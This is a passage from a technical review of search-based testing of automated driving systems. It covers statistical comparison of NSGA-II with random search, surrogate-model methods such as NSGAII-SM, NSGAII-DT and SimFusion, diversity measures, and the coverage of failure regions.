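NSGA-II relies on chance, so two runs with identical settings can end with very different fronts. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues expect that testers will often have time for only one run. To compare methods, though, researchers need several independent runs of each method, each starting from a new random population.

Suppose five runs of NSGA-II and five of random search end with these hypervolumes (invented):

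| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 10.3 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Random search | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.2 |

The *Vargha-Delaney effect size*, written A₁₂, is the chance that a randomly chosen run of the first method has a higher value than a randomly chosen run of the second, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. Of the 25 pairs here, NSGA-II has the higher value in 19, because its best three runs each beat all five random ones, the fourth beats three and the last beats one. A₁₂ is therefore 19/25 = 0.76. Sorokin and colleagues call an effect large if A₁₂ is above 0.71 or below 0.29.

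*Wilcoxon's rank-sum test* measures how easily chance alone could produce such a difference. There are 252 ways to divide ten values into two groups of five, and 56 of them are at least as lopsided as this one, in either direction. The p-value is 56/252 = 0.22, well above the usual limit of 0.05. The effect is large, but five runs of each method are too few to rule out chance. With the same effect size, ten runs of each would give a p-value of about 0.05, and 20 runs about 0.005. Because the p-value shrinks as the number of runs grows, even when the effect is small, researchers should report both the p-value and the effect size.

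Wilcoxon also devised a *signed-rank test*, which pairs each run of one method with a run of the other. Pairing makes sense if the two runs share something, such as the same initial population. Otherwise the pairing is arbitrary, and a different pairing would give a different p-value.

The choice of statistical test affects a result in the valet parking study, which used ten runs per method. Sorokin and colleagues compare how well random search and NSGA-II cover the failure region. For the strictest oracle, random search does better, but they report that the difference is not significant (p = 0.084, effect size 0.23). They name the rank-sum test, but all their exact p-values for valet parking are multiples of 1/1,024, which is what the signed-rank test produces with ten pairs. An effect size of 0.23 means 23 wins in 100 comparisons, for which the rank-sum test gives a p-value of about 0.043,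 so under that test the difference would have been significant.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues also used the signed-rank test on 40 runs per method. The predictor version of NSGA-II was significantly better than random search from 30 minutes on, with a large effect on hypervolume. Its lead over plain NSGA-II was not significant.

### Choosing what to measure

Li and colleagues recommend hypervolume as the first choice in most cases. It never ranks a solution set below one that the set dominates, and it favours balanced solutions unless the reference point is far away. They advise against IGD in software engineering because it needs a dense, even reference front, and a merged front is rarely dense and even. They prefer GD⁺ to GD for measuring closeness to the front alone. They also suggest plotting the front from the run whose hypervolume is nearest the median, since a plot of all runs is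 hard to read and the best run is not typical.

Their more important advice is to remove unwanted results before measuring anything. They describe two sets of software tests, judged by cost and by how much of the code they execute. The second set scores better on eight common indicators. But a tester who insists on executing all the code would choose the first, which does so at a cost of 450, compared with 500 for the second. In the driving example, a tester interested only in failures would apply the oracle first. The merged front then contains one scenario and the surviving population contains none, which is a much clearer difference than 10.28 against 10.10.

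The recent driving studies mostly measure failures directly. The EVITA and SimFusion experiments, both from 2026, ran for fixed times and compared methods by the collisions or other failures they found. Rigotti and colleagues did use hypervolume in their 2025 emergency-braking study, with the grid sweep in place of the true Pareto front. Fixed running times suit such comparisons because every method gets the same resources, but they don't show whether any of the searches had converged.

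### Stopped, optimal and complete

A flat hypervolume curve shows only that this run has stopped improving. It does not show that the search has found the worst cases, let alone all the failures, although testers sometimes use "converged" to mean either.

Whether the front is optimal is a separate question, and Kitamura and Tanabe consider it impossible to answer when the objectives come from a black box such as a simulator. Agreement between independent runs is better evidence than one flat curve, but the runs can all miss the same region. If a dangerous combination of settings fills one ten-thousandth of the search space, the initial populations of ten runs, with 40 scenarios each, together have only a 4 per cent chance of containing it. Small mutation steps may never reach it afterwards.

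Even the true front would leave out every failing scenario that another scenario dominates. There could be thousands of these failures, some with quite different causes. But if the oracle only sets limits on the objectives and no scenario on the true front fails, then no scenario in the search space fails.

In the valet parking study, the score for covering the failure region levelled off within 2,000 evaluations, while parts of the region remained unexplored. To get evidence about the remaining failures, a tester has to sample the search space directly. If 300 new scenarios drawn at random from the whole space reveal no failures outside the areas already found, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that undiscovered failures fill less than 1 per cent of it.

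## Saving simulations with learned predictors

A trained neural network can estimate a scenario's objective values in a fraction of a second, while the simulators described so far take between ten seconds and five minutes. Testers call such a predictor a *surrogate model*. It has to learn from simulations, so it saves time only if it replaces more simulations than its training required.

*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) reviews 14 testing methods that use learned predictors. Eight predict objective values, three use the predictor to decide where in the search space to create new scenarios, and three use it to pick promising scenarios from a larger set. A more recent method, SimFusion, predicts whether a simulator that uses little compute gives a good enough result.

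### Simulating only the scenarios that might survive

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues built NSGAII-SM for the pedestrian-warning system in 2016. It trains one neural network per objective, and it also estimates how far each network tends to be wrong. For a scenario x, the network gives a prediction F̂(x) and a margin ε, chosen so that the true value lies between F̂(x) − ε and F̂(x) + ε with 95 per cent probability. The search minimises every objective, so F̂(x) − ε is the optimistic value and F̂(x) + ε the pessimistic one. (An optimistic value here means a more dangerous scenario.)

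In this invented example, the population size is three. The simulator has already run the three parents, but the three children have only predicted ranges.

| Scenario | Closest distance (m) | Time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Parent 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Parent 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Child 1 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| Child 2 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| Child 3 | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |

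The algorithm then fills the next population as follows:

1. It ranks all six scenarios, using real values for the parents and optimistic values for the children.
2. It admits scenarios from the top of the ranking for as long as they have real values. Parents 1 and 2 get in.
3. When the next scenario in the ranking is a child without real values, it simulates the child with the best pessimistic values. This is child 2.
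4. It ranks the remaining scenarios again and goes back to step 2, until the population is full.

If the simulation of child 2 gives 1.1 m and 1.4 s, child 2 dominates parent 3, and it would dominate children 1 and 3 even if their optimistic values were correct. It therefore takes the last place in the population, and the generation needs only one simulation instead of three. Every survivor has objective values from simulation, so a bad prediction can make the algorithm discard a dangerous scenario but can't put a harmless one into the population.

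The paper's lemma gives conditions under which this doesn't happen. Suppose the top-ranked scenario has already been simulated, and F̂ᵢ(x) − εᵢ(x) ≤ Fᵢ(x) for every unsimulated scenario x and every objective i. Then it would still rank first if all scenarios were ranked by their true values. This is because replacing the optimistic value F̂ᵢ(x) − εᵢ(x) with the true value Fᵢ(x) cannot make an unsimulated scenario look more dangerous, so none of them can rank above it.

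This method works only if no scenario is more dangerous than its optimistic prediction. If child 3 would really have come within 0.9 m at 0.9 s, the algorithm has discarded a scenario that dominates parent 2, and nobody will find out because child 3 was never simulated.

With a 95 per cent margin, a true value is better than its optimistic prediction 2.5 per cent of the time. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues conclude that a generation of NSGAII-SM selects the same scenarios as plain NSGA-II with a probability of about 97.5 per cent. That seems too simple, because ten child scenarios with three objectives each require 30 predictions. If the errors were independent, the chance that none of the 30 true values is better than its optimistic prediction would be 0.975³⁰, or 47 per cent. Most violations don't affect selection, because a scenario far too poor to be selected would still be rejected if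 it were slightly better than predicted. The true probability is therefore probably between the two figures.

The proof also covers only dominance. A scenario's crowding distance depends on its neighbours' values, so replacing a neighbour's optimistic values with true ones can reorder the scenarios within a front even when the condition holds.

### The experiment on the pedestrian-warning system

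To train the networks, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues simulated 1,000 scenarios, chosen to lie far apart in the search space. For each objective they compared 18 network configurations by five-fold cross-validation, in which a network trains on 800 scenarios and predicts the other 200. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in an objective that the predictor explains. The best networks reached an R² of 0.99 for the distance to the pedestrian, 0.84 for the distance to the acute warning area and 0.89 for the time to collision.

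A predictor with an R² of 0.84 still has a typical error of √0.16 = 0.4 of the objective's standard deviation, so a 95 per cent margin extends almost 0.8 standard deviations either way. With a margin that wide, many children could be either dangerous or harmless, so the algorithm has to simulate them.

That may be why the saving was modest. NSGAII-SM needed an average of 7.9 simulations per generation instead of ten. In a 150-minute run, or about 75 simulations, this allows 9.5 generations instead of 7.5. A lower confidence level would have narrowed the margins and saved more simulations, but the search gave worse results at 80 or 90 per cent than at 95.

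NSGAII-SM, a version of NSGA-II that uses learned predictors, beat random search over 40 runs but did not significantly outperform plain NSGA-II. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant difference to too few runs. But 40 runs would very probably have revealed a large difference, so any real advantage is likely to be small or moderate.

They give more weight to its much better worst run, and recommend it as the safer choice for a tester who can run only one search. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on comparing only two runs, the worst from each method.

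### The cost of the training simulations

The 1,000 training simulations take about 33 hours at two minutes each. The 150-minute budget therefore can't include them, and the comparison with plain NSGA-II doesn't count the time needed to create the networks.

The method looks much less attractive if we count the simulations used for training. Each run of NSGAII-SM avoids about 20 simulations, so it takes about 50 runs to make up for the training. A tester who wanted a single good result could have used the same 36 hours for 14 runs of plain NSGA-II and pooled the fronts, which also protects against one bad run. The training scenarios are useful tests themselves. There are 13 times as many of them as a whole search can run, and a tester who has them should at least start the search from the most dangerous ones.

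Continued training on the simulations that the search already runs would improve the networks. The 2016 paper leaves this for future work, although the later review by Nejati and colleagues lists the method among those that update their predictors during the search.

The pedestrian-warning system is also an unusually easy case for a predictor. The software only warns the driver, so it does not affect any of the three objectives. The objectives depend almost entirely on geometry, and a short program could probably have estimated them without a simulator or a neural network. The R² values are therefore weak evidence of how well a network would predict the objectives for software that brakes or steers.

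### Restarting the search where failures are common

NSGAII-DT, the 2018 algorithm that PerturbationDrive uses, selects where to run the next simulations based on the results so far, rather than replacing simulations. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested it on an emergency braking system with nine search variables. Four describe the surroundings (precipitation, fog, visibility and road shape), and five describe the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed.

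The DT stands for *decision tree*, a classifier that splits the scenarios again and again, each time by a condition on one variable, so that failures and passes end up in different groups. In one example from the paper, 21 per cent of the first 1,200 scenarios were failures. The tree divided them in three steps:

- On curves with a radius of 10 to 40 m, 41 per cent were failures, against 2 per cent on all other roads.
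- Among the scenarios on those curves, the share rose to 51 per cent if the pedestrian's direction was below 218.6°.
- Among these, it rose to 69 per cent if the pedestrian moved at 7.2 km/h or more.

The final groups are the tree's leaves. A leaf in which more than half the scenarios fail counts as a critical region, and the algorithm starts a new NSGA-II search inside it. It skips leaves where at least 95 per cent of scenarios fail, since more simulations there would add little information. Each search uses the scenarios already in the leaf as its initial population, and crossover and mutation must stay within the leaf's limits. After five generations in each critical region, the algorithm grows a new tree from all the scenarios simulated so far and repeats the process.

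Over successive trees, the average critical region shrank from 17.2 to 3.5 per cent of the search space, and the share of failures that the tree classified correctly rose from 50 to 89 per cent. The tree had already learned from these scenarios, so this share doesn't measure how well it would predict new ones.

The regions may be more useful to engineers than the individual failures. One region covers a car driving faster than 36 km/h round a curve of 15 to 40 m radius while a pedestrian crosses at less than 6.1 km/h. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues showed three such regions to three senior engineers at the supplier IEE, one of whom had worked with them on the study. The engineers found the regions understandable and plausible, because on a tight curve the pedestrian enters the camera's view late. They suggested a camera with a wider view, a second camera, or a warning to drivers to slow down.

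The absence of an expected region can also be informative. In early results, curved roads didn't show up as critical, though the engineers had expected them to. The cause was an error in the sensor component's time-to-collision output, which made some collisions count as harmless.

### What the replication found

Nejati and colleagues repeated the comparison on a valet parking system. Two researchers who hadn't worked on the original study ran the experiments, though Nejati co-wrote both papers.

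| | Original: emergency brake | Replication: valet parking |
|---|---|---|
| Search variables | 9 | 3 |
| Objectives | 3 | 2 |
| Time per simulation | 1.2 min | 19 s |
| Runs of each method | 15 of 24 hours | 10 of 5 hours |
| Distinct failures, NSGA-II | 411 | 639 |
| Distinct failures, NSGAII-DT | 731 | 1,733 |
| Hypervolume at the end | NSGAII-DT higher | equal |
| Evenness of the front at the end | NSGAII-DT better | almost equal |

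The tree clearly helps a search collect failures. It is doubtful that it helps find more severe ones, because in the replication its early lead in hypervolume had disappeared by the end of the search.

The failure counts also need some caution. In the replication, two failures count as distinct if they differ in at least one input value. A search that restarts inside a small region full of failures will produce many that differ by a few centimetres per second, and Nejati and colleagues point out that such failures may be essentially the same. The original study used a stricter rule that required a significant margin for variables like speed, and its ratio was lower (1.8 against 2.7).

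They also report that some failures in the original study were invalid, for instance because the pedestrian had walked into the side of the car. For the replication, they changed the distance objective so that such scenarios score badly.

The same paper follows a second tool, ARIsTEO, through three years of a competition. ARIsTEO searches a learned approximation of a system for failures and then checks them on the original model. On a benchmark with a line of cars, it found violations of one requirement in all 50 trials in 2020 and in none in 2021 or 2022. The tool's configuration was the same each year, but in 2020 the requirement had a subtraction the wrong way round and the simulations were too short. The 2020 result alone would have looked like a success for the learned approximation.

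### Curved boundaries instead of boxes

A decision tree splits on one variable at a time, so its regions are boxes. In valet parking, failures depend on whether the car and the pedestrian reach the same place at the same time, so the car speeds that lead to failure depend on the pedestrian's speed and start time. The failure region is therefore more like a slanted band, and a box that contains the whole band also contains many harmless scenarios.

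Sorokin and Kerscher (2024), in *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*, replace the tree with a *support vector machine*, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary between failures and passes. Their algorithm, NSGA-II-SVM, repeats these steps:

1. Run NSGA-II for some generations over the whole search space, with a population of 20. Failures survive ahead of passes, and the usual ranking applies within each group.
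2. Train the classifier on every scenario simulated so far.
3. Draw 30 new scenarios at random from the region that the classifier marks as failing, and simulate them.
4. Start the next search from the best scenarios found up to that point.

They tested NSGA-II-SVM on a valet parking system with the same three variables and two objectives, using 1,000 evaluations per run and ten runs per method. To avoid counting near-duplicates, they divided the failing region of objective space into a 50 × 50 grid and counted at most one failure per cell. On average, NSGA-II-SVM found 93 distinct failures, NSGAII-DT found 69 and random search found 28.

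This count is fairer than one that treats any difference in the inputs as a new failure, but it still counts two failures with different causes as one if their objective values are similar. A bigger problem is that the experiment doesn't include plain NSGA-II. Besides using a different classifier from NSGAII-DT, NSGA-II-SVM keeps the population size constant, puts failures first, and continues to search the whole space. Any of these differences might explain part of the lead.

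Sorokin and Kerscher also warn that the classifier may help less with a system that rarely fails, because it would have few failures to learn from. Drawing the new scenarios could become slow too, because their program draws points from the whole space and keeps only those the classifier marks as failing. If the marked region fills one millionth of the space, 30 new scenarios take about 30 million draws.

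### Predicting when a cheap simulator is good enough

SimFusion, from 2026, combines a detailed simulator with a simple one that runs 1.8 to 4 times as fast. A classifier estimates the probability that the two would produce the same verdict on a scenario. If that probability is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the simple simulator. Otherwise, it runs in the detailed one. Sorokin and colleagues argue that agreement between the simulators is easier to learn than the objective values, because the classifier doesn't have to imitate the driving software.

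The search uses standard NSGA-II with two objectives. In the pedestrian-crossing scenario, these concern the car's speed and its distance to the pedestrian. In the lane-change scenario, they are the car's distance to other vehicles and the distance by which it misses its goal. Autoware Mini, a small version of an open-source driving system, controls the car in the pedestrian scenario and in one where another car cuts in. The motion planner FrenetiX controls the car in the lane-change scenario.

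For training data, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both simulators. The simulators gave the same verdict for 78.5 per cent of the Autoware Mini scenarios and 62.3 per cent of the FrenetiX ones, but almost all of these matching verdicts were passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7 per cent of cases.

The next table shows how many failures the detailed simulator confirmed per run, averaged over six runs. The search in the predictor column estimates objective values and skips the simulation if the whole range of the estimate lies on one side of the pass/fail limit.

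| Scenario | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Predicted objectives | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the search that used only the detailed simulator, and it ran that simulator 31 per cent less often (3,085 times compared with 4,500).

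The time SimFusion saved is too small to explain the additional failures it found. In the pedestrian scenario, the average time per test fell from 30 to 27 seconds. In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion ran slightly fewer tests than the detailed simulator alone and still found 38 per cent more failures.

Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gain to the classifier. They compared it with choosing the simulator at random, and the classifier did better by 17 per cent on Autoware Mini and 22 per cent on FrenetiX. Both improvements are much smaller than a factor of two. If SimFusion's 44 failures in the lane change are 22 per cent more than random choice found, then random choice found about 36, still more than twice the 16 found with the detailed simulator alone. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from mixing two simulators in one search, and it isn't clear why that helps so much.

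The study counts at least part of the training time. Collecting the paired results for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. Spreading this over six searches raises the time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 99 for the search with predicted objectives. A tester who runs only one three-hour search in the pedestrian scenario would need about 152 seconds per failure, against 142 with the detailed simulator alone. The method therefore saves time only from the second search onward. These times exclude the later runs that confirm failures from the simple simulator.

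SimFusion also misses failures. Sorokin and colleagues used the detailed simulator to rerun a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the simple one, and 20 per cent failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16 per cent in the lane change. A pass in the simple simulator is a reason to run other scenarios in the detailed one instead, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the software is safe.

### Where prediction fails

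Rare failures are the hardest to predict, and they are the ones testers most want help with. If failures fill 0.1 per cent of the search space, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 random training scenarios will contain none. A classifier that labels every scenario safe would still be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Margins such as those in NSGAII-SM don't help, because they are based on errors on test scenarios, which contain no failures either.

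*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) deals with systems where passes can outnumber failures by more than a million to one. Each training batch contains equal numbers of passes and failures, so the network can't do well by ignoring failures. Balancing the batches makes better use of the available failures, but it can't supply kinds of failure missing from the data.

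NSGAII-DT has a similar problem because, after the first round, it simulates new scenarios only inside critical regions. If an early decision tree puts a small cluster of failures into a mostly harmless leaf, the algorithm stops searching there and gets no new results that could correct the tree. NSGA-II-SVM is less prone to this problem because its genetic search can still leave the predicted region.

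Predictors are also less accurate where the software's behaviour changes abruptly. Suppose the parking software stops the car 1.5 m from a pedestrian who sets off after 2.0 seconds, but hits one who sets off after 2.2 seconds, because an obstacle hides the pedestrian for slightly too long. For 2.1 seconds, a smooth predictor will give a distance of about 0.75 m. The true value is probably close to either 1.5 m or 0, and an error margin of 0.3 m, based on typical errors elsewhere, would include neither. The perception tests on a grid that Schütt and colleagues describe had much the same problem. A decision tree can represent a jump, provided the search has simulated scenarios on both sides of it.

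It is hard to know in advance which kind of predictor will work. In SimFusion's pedestrian scenario, a support vector machine recognised only 3 per cent of the cases in which the simulators agreed, but 95 per cent in the cut-in scenario. A different type of classifier was best or tied for best in each of the three scenarios. *DreamTest* (2026), on testing agents trained by reinforcement learning, cites a comparison of five predictor designs in which the best design also depended on the environment.

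A poorly chosen predictor can make the search find fewer failures. In the cut-in scenario, the predictor let the search get through 825 tests per run instead of 320, but the search found a third fewer failures than it did with the detailed simulator alone.

New software versions cause a different problem, because the predictor was trained on how the old version brakes. If the new version brakes later in some situation, its true values there will be more dangerous than the optimistic predictions, a case that the lemma excludes. The algorithm would then skip the scenarios that the update made more dangerous.

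A tester can check whether the predictor is out of date by rerunning a small sample of old scenarios, say 50, with the new version. With 95 per cent margins, two or three results per objective should fall outside the predicted range. If ten do, the predictor is out of date. The 2025 resilience paper first trains its network on a stand-in for the system under test, then adjusts it with results from the real system as testing proceeds, so that testing doesn't begin with an untrained network.

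Reusing a predictor in a new situation is even harder. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) reuses one neural network for different drone missions by using geometric symmetries between them. For a car, even a mirrored scenario, such as a pedestrian coming from the left instead of the right, would need some new simulations, because traffic keeps to one side of the road and a driving system's sensors and rules may not be symmetrical.

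## Comparison with random search and coverage of failures

A tester can compare NSGA-II with random search by counting the failures each finds in the same number of simulations, or by checking how much of the failure region those failures cover. The two measures can favor different methods. In one valet parking run with 2,000 evaluations per method, Sorokin and colleagues found 429 failures with NSGA-II and 89 with random search, but the random search failures covered much more of the failure region.

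### No objective, one objective or two

*A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022) compares random search, a genetic algorithm with one objective, and NSGA-II with two. Its tool, AmbieGen, generates roads for lane-keeping software, rooms with obstacles for a mobile robot, and temperature schedules for a thermostat. The first objective measures how badly the system behaves. The second, used only by NSGA-II, measures how much a test differs from its parent.

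All three methods used simplified models of the systems instead of a simulator, so 100,000 road evaluations took about 25 minutes. The table shows the worst behaviour each method found, averaged over 30 runs.

| | Random search | One objective | NSGA-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping: largest distance from the lane centre | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| Robot: length of the path to its goal | 159 | 278 | 252 |
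| Thermostat: average error (°C) | 1.6 | about 3 | about 3 |

Both guided searches clearly beat random search. The paper reports effect size as Cliff's delta, which equals 2A₁₂ − 1. For NSGA-II against random search on lane keeping, delta is 0.886, so A₁₂ is 0.94.

The second objective made no significant difference to severity for lane keeping (though only narrowly, with p = 0.0501) or the thermostat, and on the robot it reduced severity by about 10 per cent. Its purpose is to add variety, and NSGA-II's tests were more diverse than those of the one-objective search on all three systems. That comparison somewhat favours NSGA-II, however, because it sets NSGA-II's whole Pareto front, about seven tests, against the ten highest-scoring tests from the other search, and the top ten in a genetic population are often near-copies of one another. A tester could instead pick ten high-scoring tests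 from the one-objective search that differ from each other.

### More failures per hour, or per simulation?

Humeniuk and colleagues then gave each method two hours to find roads on which a simulated car would leave its lane. A failure meant that more than 85 per cent of the car's area was outside. These are again averages over 30 runs, with the last column worked out from the other two:

| | Valid roads | Failures | Failures per 100 valid roads |
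|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 137.8 | 14 | 10 |
| Random search | 65.3 | 8 | 12 |

NSGA-II found 75 per cent more failures in the same time, but only because it had twice as many roads to simulate. Per simulation it did no better. (For random search, Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *AmbieGen*, give 9 failures instead of 8, which makes its rate slightly higher still.)

The random search in this experiment drew 5,090 roads at a time, tried them all on the simplified car model and sent only the highest-scoring one to the simulator. NSGA-II ran about as many evaluations on the simplified model but sent its whole front of about seven roads. At the speed of the earlier experiment, random search would have spent about 100 of its 120 minutes on the simplified model. Sending the best seven roads from each batch would have removed much of this disadvantage, though the other six would have scored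 a little lower than the best one.

Another version of NSGA-II ran the full simulator for every evaluation, as most of the searches in earlier sections do. It found fewer failures than every other method, including the random search that used the simplified model. Using the faster, simplified model therefore mattered more in this experiment than the choice between random and genetic search.

AmbieGen's results on the robot look stronger, with 9 failures in two hours against 2 for random search, but the paper doesn't report how many rooms each method simulated. *AmbieGen tool at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (Humeniuk, Antoniol and Khomh, 2022) reports that the tool also had the highest final score in the competition. That score ranks AmbieGen against rival tools, at least one of which, Frenetic, matched its 14 failures in the lane-keeping experiment.

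The valet parking study is a cleaner test of failures found per simulation, because both methods ran the same number of simulations. The paper plots one run of each method. With the loosest oracle, NSGA-II found almost five times as many failures as random search. With the strictest, it found 111 and random search found 10. But NSGA-II generates new scenarios from dangerous ones, so many of its failures are small variations on earlier ones.

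Sorokin and colleagues also report that NSGA-II found its first failure sooner than random search. For the three oracles, from loosest to strictest, NSGA-II took 1.5, 4.5 and 3.4 iterations on average, while random search took 5, 7 and 10. The figures for random search are surprisingly high. With the loosest oracle, 3.6 per cent of the grid points fail, so 40 random draws have a 77 per cent chance of including a failure. If an iteration means 40 evaluations for both methods, random search should need about 1.3 iterations on average with this oracle, and about 5 and 7 with the other two. Compared with these expected values, NSGA-II was clearly faster only with the strictest oracle. This makes sense because its first generation is a spread-out random sample, and selection can only help after that.

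### The genetic search on Apollo

Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, tested Baidu's Apollo with a pedestrian crossing the road from the right. The search varied the pedestrian's path and speed, the time of day, the weather and the colours of the road users. It used an ordinary genetic algorithm with a single score, although studies sometimes cite this work alongside those on NSGA-II. Only the polynomial mutation was taken from NSGA-II, and there was no crossover.

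The search minimised a score equal to the sum of the distances between the car and the other road users over the whole run, minus the length of the car's journey, minus 1,000 for each accident. Ebadi and colleagues merged the three parts because they saw no conflict between them. With 200 simulations of about ten seconds each, the genetic search caused about twice as many collisions as random search.

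The result needs some caution because many of the collisions didn't happen again when the experimenters reran the same scenario, as Apollo does not behave identically every time. Suppose a scenario leads to a crash in 30 per cent of runs. Once the genetic search has seen one crash, it will try many near-copies of that scenario, and ten of them will add about three more crashes to the count. Random search rarely tries similar scenarios again, so it adds far fewer crashes this way. The paper also reports no significance test for the difference between the two methods.

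### TESTNAV and other recent comparisons

*TESTNAV*, from August 2026, compares NSGA-II with other searches under unusually good conditions, because its experimenters know the true Pareto front. It tests an image classifier, a program that judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and a model that writes code (on two sets of programming tasks), but no driving software. The search combines four kinds of disturbance, such as blur and brightness for images or typing errors for text, each at one of six levels.

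NSGA-II recovered the known fronts up to 2.15 times faster than the other search methods. In the slowest case, however, it tried 89.3 per cent of the combinations, which is little better than random search. If a front has k points, trying combinations in random order finds them all after an average of k/(k + 1) of the combinations, or 91 per cent for a front of ten points.

*TESTNAV* also tuned NSGA-II on the same four benchmarks it then used for the comparison. The best settings were a crossover index of 1 and a mutation index of 5. Both produce far larger steps than the usual value of 20, so the search worked best when it explored widely.

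Most of the driving studies from 2025 and 2026 used baselines other than random search. Rigotti and colleagues compared NSGA-II with a regular grid, and Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with another genetic search. CORTEX-AVD has a random baseline, but its search uses one summed score. In older studies, the version of NSGA-II with learned predictors beat random search on the pedestrian-warning system. MOSAT also found more types of violation than its baselines, but those were earlier guided techniques.

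An apparent advantage over random search can also disappear when the experiment is repeated. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) reported that MORLOT found significantly more violations than random search and two many-objective genetic searches, MOSA and FITEST. MORLOT uses reinforcement learning to learn, by trial and error, which changes to make while the simulation is running. In *Reinforcement Learning For Online Testing Of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and Pietrantuono (2024) replicated the comparison with the same settings but removed a confounding factor, and MORLOT no longer beat random generation. This result does not bear directly on NSGA-II, but it is a reason to replicate the NSGA-II results too.

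Other multi-objective algorithms can outperform NSGA-II. IBEA did best in SPECTRE (2021), which selects existing driving scenarios to run again. IBEA compares solutions by a quality indicator such as hypervolume, instead of by dominance and crowding distance as NSGA-II does. This result may not carry over to creating new scenarios, which is a different problem from choosing from a fixed list.

*Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study Using Simulation-Integrated Bio-Inspired Search-Based Testing* (2022) added four test generators to a lane-keeping tool that had used only NSGA-II. The new generators include a single-objective genetic algorithm and a particle swarm, in which candidate roads move through the search space towards the best ones found so far. According to Sorokin and colleagues, work on these generators found that their tests were about equally diverse.

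### Why two measures of diversity disagree

Ebadi and colleagues found that genetic search produced more diverse failures than random search. Humeniuk and colleagues found the opposite for NSGA-II in later work with AmbieGen, as Sorokin and colleagues point out. Both results can be correct because the two groups measured different things.

Ebadi and colleagues rescaled every variable to the range −1 to 1 and calculated the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between each pair of failing scenarios. The average distance from a failure to the others was 4.1 to 4.7 for the genetic search and 3.2 to 4.2 for random search.

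Humeniuk and colleagues use the *Jaccard distance*, which counts how many parts two tests have in common:

D = 1 − (number of shared parts) / (number of different parts in the two tests together)

A road's parts are its segments, and two segments count as shared if their lengths and angles are similar enough. If two roads have five segments each and share three, they have seven different segments between them, so D = 1 − 3/7 ≈ 0.57.

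Euclidean and Jaccard distance can rank the same pairs of scenarios in opposite order. For example, suppose each scenario has 20 variables and each variable counts as one part. If two scenarios differ in one variable by its full range and match in the other 19, their Euclidean distance is 2 and their Jaccard distance is 1 − 19/21, or about 0.10. If they instead differ by 0.4 in every variable, which is too much for any to count as shared, their Euclidean distance falls to about 1.8 but their Jaccard distance rises to its maximum of 1.

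A genetic search can therefore do well on one diversity measure and badly on the other. Crossover copies whole segments from one road to another, which lowers the Jaccard distance between them, but the search on Apollo had no crossover. Euclidean distance tends to be higher when a search pushes variables to the ends of their ranges. Two values drawn evenly from −1 to 1 typically differ by about 0.8, compared with about 1.4 for two values drawn only from the ends. If the dangerous scenarios lie at the extremes, the genetic search gets a higher diversity score for finding them.

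The studies also measured diversity over different sets of tests. Ebadi and colleagues included only failures. AmbieGen averages over all pairs of tests in a suite, typically the 30 best, whether or not they fail, and harmless roads can differ in many ways. When Humeniuk and colleagues compared only the failures from the lane-keeping simulations in 2022, they found no significant difference in diversity between NSGA-II and random search (p = 0.912).

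Neither measure shows how much of the failure region a search has found. Suppose the failure region is a line from 0 to 1. One search finds failures at 0, 0, 1 and 1, and another finds them at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The average distance between pairs is 0.67 for the first and 0.56 for the second, so the first looks more diverse even though it found no failures between the two ends.

### The argument that a front cannot cover a region

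Sorokin and colleagues give a general reason to expect poor coverage from NSGA-II and other searches based on dominance. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The search optimises several objectives at once and compares scenarios by dominance.
2. The oracle's failures fill a part of objective space that has as many dimensions as there are objectives. In valet parking, the limits on closeness and speed mark out an area, not a line.
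3. A Pareto front for m objectives has at most m − 1 dimensions. With two objectives, only one speed can be undominated for each closeness score, so the front is at most a curve.
4. The front therefore cannot fill the failing part of objective space.
5. If no search variable or objective is redundant, the same is true in the search space. The failure region has n dimensions, one for each variable, and the scenarios on the front form a set with at most n − 1.
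6. A search that finds the front will therefore cover the failure region poorly.

The first two steps are assumptions, and they fit most of the driving studies. The next two follow from the definition of dominance.

Driving objectives can violate the condition that step 5 depends on. A distance objective is often zero for every collision. If the car also hits the pedestrian at the same top speed in every collision, a block of settings ties for the best values on both objectives. The Pareto front is then a single point in objective space, produced by scenarios that fill a volume of the search space.

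The inference from dimensions to coverage in step 6 is the weakest part of the argument. Any finite set of tests has zero dimensions, but the 2,000 scenarios of a random search can still cover a box with three variables quite well. A curve can also pass close to every point in a region if the region is narrow or the curve winds through it. A tester needs to know how far a typical failure lies from the nearest test, and counting dimensions does not give that distance. Sorokin and colleagues themselves write at one point that the front "likely" cannot ensure good coverage.

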